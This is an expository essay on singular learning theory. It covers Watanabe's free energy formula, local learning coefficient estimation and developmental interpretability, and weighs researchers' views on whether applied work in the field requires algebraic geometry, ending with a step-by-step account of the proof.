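# Whether Productive Work in Singular Learning Theory Requires Algebraic Geometry

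## The theory, its main formula and the place of algebraic geometry in it

Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2001 with his students and collaborators. It covers statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. These include neural networks and several older families of models that statisticians use routinely. Watanabe proved the main theorems with algebraic geometry, the study of solution sets of polynomial equations, and he called his 2009 textbook *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

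Around 2020, a group at the University of Melbourne began to apply the theory to deep learning. AI safety researchers have since used it to study how structure forms inside a network during training. Much of this newer work uses one of Watanabe's formulas and a numerical estimator for one number in it, and researchers can run the estimator without knowing any algebraic geometry. So how much of the mathematics researchers need depends on the work they are doing.

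### Models, posteriors and free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting of its d numerical parameters w. In a neural network, w is the full list of weights, and the distribution is over outputs given an input. The data, X₁ to Xₙ, come from an unknown true distribution q.

A Bayesian begins with a prior φ(w), a density describing how plausible each parameter w is before any data arrive. The likelihood of w is the probability it assigns to the data, p(X₁|w)···p(Xₙ|w). The posterior, which is the distribution over parameters given the data, is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the total is one. In this theory, "learning" means how the posterior changes as the number of data points n grows. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which is a different process. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*,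 a 2024 podcast interview, Murfet, one of the Melbourne mathematicians, said that carrying predictions over from the Bayesian process to gradient descent is not yet theoretically justified.

The loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(x|w) on fresh data from q. The population loss gap, K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), is how much worse w does than w₀, a parameter with the lowest loss. It is zero at the best parameters and positive everywhere else. If some parameter reproduces q exactly, q is called realizable, and K(w) is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In practice, q is seldom realizable, but the theory also covers many unrealizable cases if the variance of the log loss meets a condition. Watanabe (2024) states this condition in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between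 Statistical Mechanics*.

The last object is the free energy:

$$F_n = -\log \int p(X_1|w)\cdots p(X_n|w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

The integral is the likelihood averaged over the prior. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes it as the probability the model assigns to the sample before anyone chooses a parameter. A low free energy means that the model, including its prior, predicted the data well. The same integral over a region U of parameter space gives a free energy for that region, and the posterior share of U is proportional to exp(−Fₙ(U)). Regions of low free energy therefore hold most of the posterior, so one can predict where Bayesian learning will end up by estimating the free energy of different regions.

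### Why the Gaussian approximation fails

The textbook way to evaluate that integral works for regular models. A model is regular if it meets two conditions. Different parameters must give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameters move, must be invertible everywhere. Near its single best parameter, the loss of a regular model then looks like a bowl, and with enough data the posterior looks like a Gaussian sitting at the bottom. The Laplace approximation replaces the integrand with that Gaussian. The integral contributes a factor (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, and taking minus the logarithm gives

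$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \frac{d}{2}\log n + O_p(1)$$

where Lₙ is the average log loss on the sample and the last term stays bounded (in probability) as n grows. Drop the bounded term and put the best-fitting parameter in place of w₀, and this is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, a common tool for choosing between models. Each parameter costs half a log n.

A singular model breaks one of the two conditions. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, the determinant is zero, and the Laplace formula divides by zero. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight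 vector, so restricting the analysis to one region of parameter space doesn't avoid the problem.

Murfet told AXRP that this scaling symmetry alone would be a boring technicality, because it is the same everywhere. The subject is interesting because different solutions have different amounts and kinds of freedom. In a simple case from Levine, if a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values. Two such sets of free directions can also cross. At the crossing point one can move along either set but not both at once, and no smooth change of coordinates turns the crossing into a bowl.

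The same problem affects models other than neural networks. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019), a general statistics review, lists mixture models, factor analysis, hidden Markov models and reduced-rank regression among the singular models for which the Laplace approximation is invalid. The practical consequences can be large. For a network with a million parameters and a million data points, the BIC complexity penalty is about 6.9 million, which would imply that almost nobody should ever choose a neural network. Murfet and colleagues call that argument a serious mathematical error, since it applies a formula for regular models to a singular one. The failure of the Laplace approximation already follows from the zero determinant, but they also illustrated it with an experiment in which Laplace approximations on the last layers of a toy network gave prediction errors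 at least ten times those of the other approximations tested.

### The free energy formula

Watanabe's replacement holds for regular and singular models alike:

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

The first term is n times the loss at the best parameter. It favors accuracy and grows fastest. The second is the complexity penalty, in which d/2 is replaced by λ, the learning coefficient, known in algebraic geometry as the real log canonical threshold. The third is a small correction that depends on the multiplicity m, an integer between 1 and d. The final term is bounded and contains everything else, including most of the prior's influence. Nobody knows it in general, and Murfet concedes that such lower-order terms could in principle hide the effects predicted from the leading terms.

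For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the one behind BIC. For a singular model, λ is usually smaller than d/2, provided the prior does not vanish at the singular points. In the realizable case, the learning coefficient λ also determines the expected error of the Bayesian prediction on new data, which is λ/n to leading order.

Both λ and m have a definition that needs nothing more than the idea of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the parameters with K(w) at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

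$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

for some constant c. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that nearly optimal parameters are plentiful. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reads the exponent as an amount of information: when m = 1, halving an already small error tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a good enough parameter.

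A heuristic argument links the volume law to free energy. With n data points, one cannot reliably distinguish the best parameter from parameters whose loss gap is below about 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n in the volume law shows that these indistinguishable parameters have volume of order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, which gives the middle terms of Watanabe's formula. The proof also has to deal with the randomness of the data and with K, which may have a very complicated shape.

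In a model with one parameter w between −1 and 1 and K(w) = w^(2k) for a positive whole number k, the condition K(w) ≤ ε means |w| ≤ ε^(1/(2k)). The good parameters therefore form an interval of length 2ε^(1/(2k)), which gives λ = 1/(2k), and m = 1 because the length contains no logarithm. With k = 1 the loss is an ordinary bowl and λ = 1/2, which is d/2. With k = 2 the bottom is flatter and λ = 1/4. At n = 1,000,000 (log n ≈ 13.8), the penalty λ log n is 6.9 for k = 1 and 3.5 for k = 2. If one model contained a region of each type with equal loss at the bottom, the flatter region would hold n^(1/4) ≈ 32 times as much of the posterior, up to a constant factor.

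With two parameters, a logarithm can appear. Let K = a²b² for a and b between −1 and 1. The best parameters are the points on the two axes, and the region where K ≤ ε is a cross-shaped neighbourhood of them with area of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The table compares this with other small examples and gives the penalty, λ log n − (m−1) log log n, for each.

| K | Parameters | λ | m | Penalty at n = 1,000,000 |
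|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 6.9 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| a² + b² | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13.8 |
| a²b² | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| a²b⁴ | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 3.5 |

The interesting predictions come from the trade-off between the first two terms. Suppose region A has λ = 5 and region B has λ = 10, but the best loss in B is lower by 0.001. At n = 10,000, B's lower loss gives it an advantage of 10, but its extra complexity carries a penalty of 46, so A holds nearly all the posterior. At n = 100,000, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 58, so B holds nearly all of it. The switch happens near n = 55,000. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the posterior jumping at critical sample sizes, whereas in a regular model it would only concentrate more tightly around one point.

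A learning coefficient measures complexity relative to one way of parametrizing a model, so a lower λ does not always mean a simpler function in the everyday sense. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, partly in answer to a critic. The model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and predicts w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model reproduces the lookup table, the squared error behaves like w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, where it reproduces the simple function, λ is 1/2. At a million data points the penalties are 0.9 and 6.9, and the smaller penalty favours the lookup table. Whether λ agrees with other notions of simplicity in real networks is an open question.

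### What algebraic geometry contributes

Algebraic geometry studies the solution sets of polynomial equations, such as the circle x² + y² = 1 or the pair of crossing lines ab = 0. A large part of the subject concerns singularities, the points where such a set crosses itself or comes to a sharp cusp. The best parameters of a statistical model form a set of this sort, the solutions of K(w) = 0. (K is often a convergent power series rather than a polynomial, but the tools needed here still apply.) In every example above, K was a power, a product or a sum of two squares, and school geometry was enough to find the volume. For a realistic network, K is an enormous expression in which the same weights appear many times, and its zero set may cross itself in ways that nobody can picture. It is not obvious that the volume still follows a clean power law.

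Resolution of singularities deals with this. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that one can always find new coordinates u, with w = g(u), in which K is locally a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d). The change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor that is also a product of powers, u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d), times something positive. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all local patches, and m counts how many coordinates in one patch reach that minimum. For K = a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²) and stretches area by a factor |u|, so the rule gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, in agreement with d/2. Such coordinates exist for every analytic K, so the volume law holds for all of them and λ is always a ratio of whole numbers. The new coordinates also turn the integral in the free energy into a standard one, and Lin, in *Understanding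 the fundamental integral in singular learning*, calls that integral the core interface between the theory and algebraic geometry. In the 2024 review, Watanabe describes algebraic approaches as "necessary" for deriving the formula.

Algebraic geometry is needed to derive the formula, but what λ means can be stated without it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), from a different research group, introduces λ in a few lines as the exponent of a basin's volume before turning to its own measurements.

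### The local learning coefficient and developmental interpretability

Training a network produces one setting of the weights, w*, and an experimenter wants to know about its neighbourhood. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the learning coefficient of a small ball around w*. It is the volume exponent for the parameters in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Lau and colleagues define it for a w* that is a local minimum of the population loss. If the loss near w* is a sum of r squares in suitable coordinates, the LLC is r/2, whatever the total number of weights.

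Their estimator is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big[\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\Big]$$

The average is over a softened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n and an extra term keeps the samples near w*. Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is small-batch gradient descent with random noise added at each step. In effect, the method perturbs the trained weights slightly, measures how much the loss rises on average, and rescales the result.

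The one-parameter example shows why this recovers λ. Suppose we ignore the randomness of the data and give w a density proportional to exp(−t w^(2k)), with t = n/log n. Integration by parts, which is first-year calculus, then shows that the average of t w^(2k) is exactly 1/(2k), the correct value of λ. The general result rests on Watanabe's theorems, which do not settle whether SGLD samples well enough in millions of dimensions.

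Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms in a neural network during training, largely with tools of this kind. A researcher estimates the LLC at many checkpoints and looks for periods when it changes quickly, on the hypothesis that new internal structure is forming then. Murfet told AXRP that language models of about three million parameters pass through four or five such stages, most of them hardly visible in the loss curve. A related tool, the susceptibility, measures how one component of a network responds to a change in the data. It is a covariance under a posterior around the trained weights. Levine, who is sympathetic to the program, says its results so far come from relatively small networks and their validation is preliminary, though related estimators have already found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model.

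### Four kinds of work and three depths of knowledge

"Working in singular learning theory" can mean at least four different things, and they do not draw on the same mathematics.

One kind of work is using the formula or an estimator. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings, and found that the settings that gave higher test accuracy also gave lower estimated LLCs. They compared the estimates only with one another, because nobody knows the true values for that network. This kind of work requires programming, careful use of the sampler and some judgment about when an estimate is meaningful.

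Another is computing λ exactly for a given model, which ranges from trivial to very hard. For a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. When K splits into two parts that share no parameters, λ is the sum of their learning coefficients if K is the sum of the parts, and the smaller of the two if K is their product. These shortcuts don't suffice for models with several interacting layers, so one has to find a resolution by hand. According to Murfet, each model used to occupy one doctoral student and involve "hardcore algebraic geometry".

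To get a free energy formula for a small ball, Lau and colleagues use Watanabe's proof and add the assumption that w* is at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the ball. Without this assumption, the ball could contain a more degenerate minimum, which would have a smaller coefficient, and the formula would then describe that point instead of w*. To see why the assumption is needed, someone checking the proof must understand how the coefficient of a region depends on its points, but does not need to be able to construct a resolution.

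Finally, proving a new theorem in singular learning theory does not always mean proving a new one in algebraic geometry. For example, Elliott and colleagues extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Their proof follows Watanabe's, and the main additions they name are a central limit theorem for data that are not identically distributed and a new technical condition.

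Knowledge of algebraic geometry also comes in degrees. The first level is being able to cite a theorem, which means knowing what Hironaka's result assumes and concludes but taking its proof on trust. The second is following the proof well enough to say which step would fail if a hypothesis were dropped. The third is proving new results in algebraic geometry. A reader can follow Watanabe's derivation line by line and still only cite Hironaka, so anyone who claims to follow the proof should always name the theorem. Working out a resolution by hand for a new model doesn't fit neatly into these levels. It takes fluency with the technique, and whether it counts as new geometry depends on how difficult the model's singularities are.

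Four kinds of work and three depths make a grid of twelve cells, and the answer may differ between cells. Someone who runs estimators may need to cite one theorem or none, while someone computing λ for a new architecture may need years of training. A research team can have people in several cells, so what the team needs may differ from what each member needs.

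## What researchers have said about needing the mathematics

Disagreements about the mathematics of singular learning theory often involve two separate questions. Some researchers doubt that the theory adds anything to simpler accounts of why neural networks learn what they learn. Others think it adds a lot but disagree about how much of it a user has to understand. A researcher can consistently think that the theory matters and that most people who apply it never need to read its proofs.

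### Whether counting parameters is enough

In his 2023 post *My impression of singular learning theory*, Ege Erdil restated the theory without "digressions about blowing up singularities and birational invariants" and asked experts what he had left out. (Blowing up is the basic step in resolving a singularity.) Erdil calls himself "by no means an expert" on the subject.

Erdil's version has no limits or integrals. A computer stores each weight with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of possible settings, and many settings implement the same function. Erdil measures a function's complexity by the share of settings that implement it, with a larger share meaning lower complexity. He treats stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as a random walk that, in the long run, visits each setting with a probability that falls exponentially with its loss. If 100,000 out of a million settings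 implement one function, 10 implement another, and both functions have the same loss, training is 10,000 times as likely to end at the first. If functions with large shares also tend to be ones that a short program can compute, training favours simple functions, which would help explain why networks do well on new data.

Erdil treats the claim about SGD as a basic fact about random walks of this kind. But the noise in real training may not behave that way, so his account has much the same gap between theory and training as Watanabe's.

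One commenter thought that none of this was specific to singular learning theory, saying that the idea that many parameters map to simple functions goes back to the 1990s, "no algebraic geometry required". But the commenter credited the theory with adding that, as the data grow, the parameters that matter cluster around singular points, such as the places where the set of best parameters crosses itself. The commenter could see why SGD would drift into broad basins, but not why it would move toward the special points where several basins meet.

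Erdil accepted that the worst singularities dominate in the limit, and that his own picture doesn't capture this because it fixes one scale and can't describe what happens as the scale shrinks. He complained that he couldn't use this knowledge to make any new prediction about neural networks. He argued that if smooth behaviour were essential to generalization, networks should have generalized worse as engineers moved to lower-precision numbers, and he didn't think they had.

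Another commenter used a model with two weights to argue that the theory can favour one parameter over another even when both implement the same function. Erdil asked why anyone would need to know that, since the function determines how the network generalizes. The commenter answered that training stops after finitely many steps, so a network that stops near a singular point may have ended up closer to a good function than one that stops near an ordinary point. The commenter was guessing and wasn't confident that the theory's proponents would give the same answer.

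*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) also discusses early stopping. It describes an argument that an unfinished training run creates "pseudo-singularities", because many different functions can reach the same loss in a given number of steps. The author expects this to be very hard to model outside simple cases such as a convex quadratic loss. If the argument is right, researchers lack a theory of training dynamics, and knowing more about the singularities of K would not provide one.

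### The objection to analytic functions

Erdil also objected to the assumption in Watanabe's theorems that K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. An analytic function's values on any small region determine its values everywhere, so Erdil thinks that pretending a network is analytic distorts it more than pretending it is smooth. He points out that approximating the network with polynomials, which are analytic, doesn't solve this problem. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, but two functions with nearly equal values can have quite different singularities.

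A small example shows that he is right. For w between −1 and 1, the functions w⁴ and w⁴ + 0.0001w² differ by at most 0.0001. But the first has λ = 1/4 and the second has λ = 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero.

The same example suggests that the problem may matter less in practice than in the theorem. The quadratic term is the larger of the two only when |w| is below 0.01, where K is less than about 0.00000002. Since n data points can only resolve loss gaps of about 1/n or more, the term makes little difference until there are tens of millions of data points. With far fewer, the posterior behaves as though λ were 1/4. Someone with a fixed amount of data wants the exponent that holds at that sample size, which may not be the exact learning coefficient.

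*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* develops a similar point into a general criticism. The post accepts that Watanabe's limit is mathematically true but argues that, because neural networks have so many parameters, the error at realistic amounts of data could be very large, perhaps even exponential in something like the number of parameters. The exact result also requires the singularity to remain exact however much data arrives. If the criticism is correct, it weakens the case for computing exact learning coefficients of real networks, which is the work that uses the most algebraic geometry. It is less of a problem for measurements that researchers make and interpret at one scale.

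A commenter who liked Erdil's presentation replied that the volume definition of λ is essentially what Erdil had written down, that stating it takes only calculus, and that one needs resolution of singularities only to compute the value. On this view the theory matters, but people can understand its central quantity without knowing the geometry. This is mostly right, though resolution also guarantees that the exponent exists.

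### What Murfet thinks the theory adds

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) is also sceptical of the theory's significance, especially for explaining generalization. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, had that post in mind when he asked Murfet what people can learn from a learning coefficient about things they cared about before hearing of the theory.

Murfet answered that it yields testable predictions. If two candidate solutions differ in complexity and loss, researchers can work out which has the higher probability under the Bayesian posterior, then check whether SGD tends to find the same one. In his group's work on a toy model of superposition (a small network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions), SGD's behavior did seem to match the posterior. He called the general case "very unclear".

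Murfet also disputes a step that Erdil's account relies on, from "many parameters implement this function" to "a short program computes this function". Some well-known AI safety arguments likewise treat the bias of training as a preference for short descriptions. Murfet told AXRP that this is "simply wrong" as an account of what the Bayesian posterior prefers. He and his student Will Troiani studied a setting in which the parameters encode a program for a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. In the sum-of-squares case, the local learning coefficient is much like description length, because it depends only on how many variables one has to specify. Once the machine's execution is slightly random, the posterior also favours programs that tolerate errors, and these may be longer than fragile programs that do the same job.

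This correction is real, but seeing it may not require algebraic geometry. Erdil's count also favours error-tolerant solutions, since more parameter settings implement them. His further assumption that the count tracks program length fails, though he had stated it as a condition. The geometry becomes useful for working out exactly how much extra program length robustness can offset in the posterior.

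### The case for the full theory

Murfet's strongest statement about needing the mathematics concerns people who build the theory. He said that if you want a "thoroughgoing, deep theory" of how neural networks learn in the Bayesian sense, "you have to be proving theorems in the generality that singular learning theory is". Murfet trained as an algebraic geometer and spent decades in related fields before he turned to deep learning. When he first opened Watanabe's textbook, he thought its claim that geometry is useful for statistics couldn't possibly be true, and he put the book away for a while.

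He asks much less of people who use the theory. He said the local learning coefficient is meaningful as a description of how the loss changes when the weights are perturbed, whether or not SGD resembles Bayesian learning. If the measurements keep agreeing with other evidence about a network's structure, he expects the missing proof of that resemblance to seem "a little bit academic". Mathematicians can look for the proof while others run experiments. He was talking about the link to SGD, so this is only indirect evidence about the need for algebraic geometry.

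Between building the estimator and using it, someone has to know which changes to its settings are legitimate. One setting is the inverse temperature, the power to which the likelihood is raised before sampling. Murfet said that it is fine to use a different value from the usual one, but that the reason is theoretical and fewer people can check it. A team can therefore manage with one person who understands the argument, provided the others consult that person.

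When Filan asked for open problems, Murfet sorted them by the listener's background. He wanted experts in Bayesian sampling to find out why SGLD works as well as it does, and people from machine learning to apply the existing tools to more systems. He had questions for geometers about how singularities deform, which he thinks are relevant to what happens to a model when its data change. In 2024 he could name only three people working on the theory with a strong background in geometry: himself, his doctoral student Zhongtian Chen, and Simon Lehalleur. Even they find it hard to get intuition from resolution of singularities, and they have been developing an alternative based on jet schemes, another tool from algebraic geometry.

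Watanabe's own statements are more sweeping. In a 2000 conference paper, *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, he wrote, "Algebraic geometry is essential to learning theory." In *Introduction and Recent Advance of Algebraic Geometry and Learning Theory* (2010), he told students that because many learning machines are singular, algebraic geometry "is necessary to understand their learning processes". His 2024 review, in which deriving the asymptotic formulas is what requires algebra, better fits a narrower reading of this claim. Read literally, it would mean that most people who now estimate learning coefficients don't understand what they are studying. Neither the 2000 nor the 2010 statement is advice on what an applied researcher should learn. Watanabe also has an obvious stake, since he describes his main achievement as the discovery of algebro-geometric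 structures in statistical learning theory.

### Teachers and users

Joe Suzuki, a statistician at Osaka University, has written that he heard Watanabe lecture on algebraic geometry and learning around 1999 and "could not understand" the talk at all. Suzuki was publishing on algebraic curves at the time and felt confident in both Bayesian statistics and algebraic geometry. So a background in algebraic geometry was not enough to follow the theory, at least from a single lecture.

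In the preface to his textbook *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan*, Suzuki (2023) says that the theory draws on algebraic geometry, empirical processes (the study of random fluctuations across a whole family of functions) and zeta functions, but uses "only a small part" of each. The book's intended readers include people with first-year university statistics, and its chapter on algebraic geometry takes up about 20 of more than 230 pages. Because he is selling a textbook, Suzuki has a reason to make the theory sound accessible. He also admits that writing the book took a year instead of the expected six months, partly because he found that he had only understood the surface of the theory.

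Suzuki also worries about people who skip the theory. Standard software makes it easy to compute WAIC and WBIC, Watanabe's criteria for comparing models, and Suzuki suspects that most users trust the advice to use them whenever a model is singular. But the theory doesn't cover every singular model, and someone who has learned only the advice may not know when it stops applying. Such a user needs to learn the conditions in the theorem, which doesn't require being able to resolve a singularity.

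Watanabe's teaching is less demanding than his abstracts. According to Suzuki, he avoids difficult topics out of consideration for students, and his 2019 lectures at Osaka felt more like general Bayesian theory. Suzuki would have taught those topics even if it drove students away.

In developmental interpretability, the view that the free energy formula is enough is mainly implicit in researchers' work. The image-classifier comparisons by Lau, Furman and their colleagues are an example, though the team did not present them as an argument about what researchers should know. The researchers who launched the program in 2023 described hopes ranging from "mundane" to "profound." At the mundane end, they hoped the theory would supply quantities for detecting changes during training, which requires an estimator that works. At the profound end, they hoped to relate structures inside networks to changes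 in the geometry of singularities, which is hard to imagine without geometers.

Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organization that works on developmental interpretability, argued for theory in a talk titled *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025). He compared AI to the steam engine, which engineers needed a science to make safe. At the start of the talk, he told listeners that he would sketch the basics without getting too far into the mathematics. The comparison supports having a theory but doesn't establish how many people need to master it.

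Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher with her own mathematical research program, has reviewed the developmental interpretability agenda. She finds it one of the most interesting in the field because it tries to understand deep learning "head on" with a powerful mathematical tool and balances theory and experiment. She would give generalization a more central place than phase transitions. While discussing how transitions in SGD differ from those in the Bayesian posterior, she says the theory still lacks key pieces, and she thinks that with them it would become the theory for understanding deep learning. She does not say that experimenters should learn more algebraic geometry.

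### How far to trust these opinions

People can report fairly reliably what they found difficult and what they used, so Suzuki's account of failing to follow a lecture is good evidence that the theory is hard to learn. They are less reliable about what they could have done without. Murfet already knew algebraic geometry when he started on the subject, so he can't say from experience which of his ideas he would have missed without it. Erdil and some of his commenters disclaim expertise, and a person who doesn't know the proofs would have trouble noticing a mistake that the proofs would have exposed. Finding out whether a given result depends on algebraic geometry requires going through the argument for it and checking where the geometry is used.

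## What the proofs use, and what could replace it

The claim that singular learning theory doesn't need algebraic geometry may mean that λ can be defined without it, that the free energy formula can be proved without it, or that people can use the formula without reading any proof. Only some of these claims are true. Telling which requires going through the proof and noting which branch of mathematics each step uses.

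Watanabe (2009), in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, covers all the steps in a few pages. His theorem concerns prediction errors in regression with Gaussian noise, but a bound in the appendix also yields the free energy formula. He assumes that the true distribution is realizable and that the parameter set is closed and bounded.

### The proof step by step

Subtract nLₙ(w₀) from the free energy. What remains is −log Zₙ, where

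$$Z_n = \int e^{-nK_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw, \qquad K_n(w) = L_n(w) - L_n(w_0)$$

Kₙ is the loss gap on the sample, so it is random, and K is its average. The aim is to show that Zₙ has order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), up to a random factor that neither diverges nor tends to zero. Taking minus the logarithm then gives the formula.

**Discarding bad parameters.** Watanabe first throws away every parameter with K(w) above some small fixed ε. Their share of the integral falls exponentially in n. The whole integral can't fall that fast, because K is at most a constant over n in a ball of radius n^(−1/2) around w₀, and that ball has volume of order n^(−d/2). (This is also a quick way to see that λ can't exceed d/2 when the prior is positive at w₀.)

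**Changing coordinates.** Near the best parameters, Watanabe applies Hironaka's theorem to the product of K, the functions that mark the edge of the parameter set, and the part of the prior that may vanish. He uses the product so that one change of coordinates, w = g(u), simplifies every factor. The region splits into finitely many boxes, and in each box K is a product of powers, which he abbreviates as u^(2k).

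**The Jacobian.** The change of coordinates also brings in the volume-stretching factor, which Watanabe writes as u^h times something positive.

**The zeta function.** Watanabe then studies

$$\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

for complex numbers z. In a box, apart from the positive factor, this breaks up into one-variable integrals of the form

$$\int_0^1 u^{2kz+h}\,du = \frac{1}{2kz+h+1}$$

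The right-hand side is defined for every z except −(h+1)/(2k), where it has a pole. The largest pole over all the boxes is −λ, and m is its order, the number of factors that diverge there together. A given K has infinitely many resolutions, but the definition of ζ doesn't involve any of them, so λ and m can't depend on the choice of resolution.

The density of states v(t) is the rate at which the prior volume of {K ≤ t} grows as t increases. The function ζ(z) is the Mellin transform of v, the integral of t^z v(t). Inverting the transform shows that the pole at −λ makes v(t) behave like t^(λ−1)(log 1/t)^(m−1) for small t. If the loss were not random, we would want the integral of e^(−nt)v(t), and substituting t = s/n shows that it has order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, points to Karamata's Tauberian theorem, a classical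 result in analysis, as a shorter link between the volume law and this integral.

**The random fluctuation.** The actual integral contains Kₙ, and nKₙ(w) = nK(w) − √n ηₙ(w), where ηₙ is a random function that is approximately Gaussian for large n. Both terms go to zero as w approaches a best parameter, so it matters which shrinks faster. The natural way to compare them is the ratio ηₙ/√K, which is zero over zero at a best parameter.

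Suppose K = a² + b² and the noise is aZ₁ + bZ₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are random numbers. Divided by √K, the noise is Z₁cos θ + Z₂sin θ, where θ is the direction from the origin to (a, b). The quotient has no single value at the origin, because it depends on the direction of approach. In polar coordinates the problem disappears, since θ is then a coordinate. Blowing up a point does much the same thing by replacing the point with the set of directions through it. In Watanabe's resolved coordinates,

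$$nK_n = n\,u^{2k} - \sqrt{n}\,u^{k}\,\xi_n(u)$$

and ξₙ is well behaved everywhere, including at the singularities. A central limit theorem for random functions shows that its maximum size, M, stays bounded in probability.

The last step of the argument bounds the absolute value of the noise term by ½nu^(2k) + ½M². So Zₙ lies between e^(−M²/2) times the non-random integral at sample size 3n/2 and e^(M²/2) times the non-random integral at sample size n/2. Both integrals have order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), so M affects only the bounded term of the free energy. Watanabe's appendix has a bound of this kind, but he only outlines its proof and that of a sharper estimate he needs for the prediction errors.

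| Step | Branch of mathematics |
|---|---|
| Discard parameters with K above ε | Analysis and probability |
| Turn K into a product of powers | Algebraic geometry |
| Account for the stretching of volume | Calculus, once Hironaka's theorem has supplied the form of the factor |
| Find the largest pole of ζ | Complex analysis |
| Pass from the pole to v(t) and the integral | Analysis |
| Make sense of the noise divided by √K | Algebraic geometry (the same coordinates) |
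| Bound the noise | Probability |

The proofs therefore use algebraic geometry twice. The second use, in handling the noise, is easy to overlook because the coordinates have already been introduced.

### Replacing the analysis with probability

The complex analysis is optional. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer wanted a derivation that ordinary statisticians could follow, so in *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) they treat the parameter as a random draw from the prior and look at −log K. When K is a product of powers, −log K is a sum of independent exponential terms, one per coordinate, each with rate (h+1)/(2k).

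The volume of {K ≤ ε} is the probability that the sum exceeds log(1/ε). For small ε, the terms with the smallest rate dominate, which gives ε^λ. If m terms share that rate, their sum has a gamma distribution, whose tail contributes the extra factor (log 1/ε)^(m−1). The method uses no zeta function or Mellin transform, and for K = a²b² with a and b uniform between 0 and 1, it gives the exact area, √ε(1 + ½log(1/ε)).

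But Bhattacharya and colleagues assume that K is a product of powers, citing Hironaka's theorem as justification. They also treat the noise in the resolved coordinates. So they have removed most of the specialist analysis but kept the algebraic geometry.

Sometimes the product form is easy to reach without a blow-up or Hironaka's theorem. One of their examples, taken from Watanabe, is a tiny neural network that predicts θ₁tanh(θ₂x) when the correct output is always zero. Here K is θ₁²θ₂² times a positive function of θ₂. Absorbing that function into a new coordinate leaves a product of two squares, so λ = 1/2.

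### A cusp, worked two ways

A slightly harder case is a model that predicts a normal random variable with variance 1 and mean x² − y³, where x and y are the parameters and the true mean is zero. If we drop a factor of ½, which doesn't affect λ, then K = (x² − y³)². The best parameters form the curve x² = y³, which has a cusp at the origin.

Expanding K gives x⁴ − 2x²y³ + y⁶, which has no quadratic terms, so the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is zero at the origin. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) proved in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that the rank of the Hessian is at most 2λ. Here this bound gives only λ ≥ 0.

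The area of the region where K ≤ ε gives λ and m. Let δ = √ε, so that K ≤ ε means |x² − y³| ≤ δ. Near the origin, this region is roughly the box |x| ≤ δ^(1/2), |y| ≤ δ^(1/3), with area of order δ^(5/6). Further out, the region follows the two branches of the curve. At height y, each branch has width about δ/y^(3/2), and integrating these widths from y = δ^(1/3) to y = 1 also gives an area of order δ^(5/6). The total area is therefore of order δ^(5/6) = ε^(5/12), with no logarithmic factor, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1.

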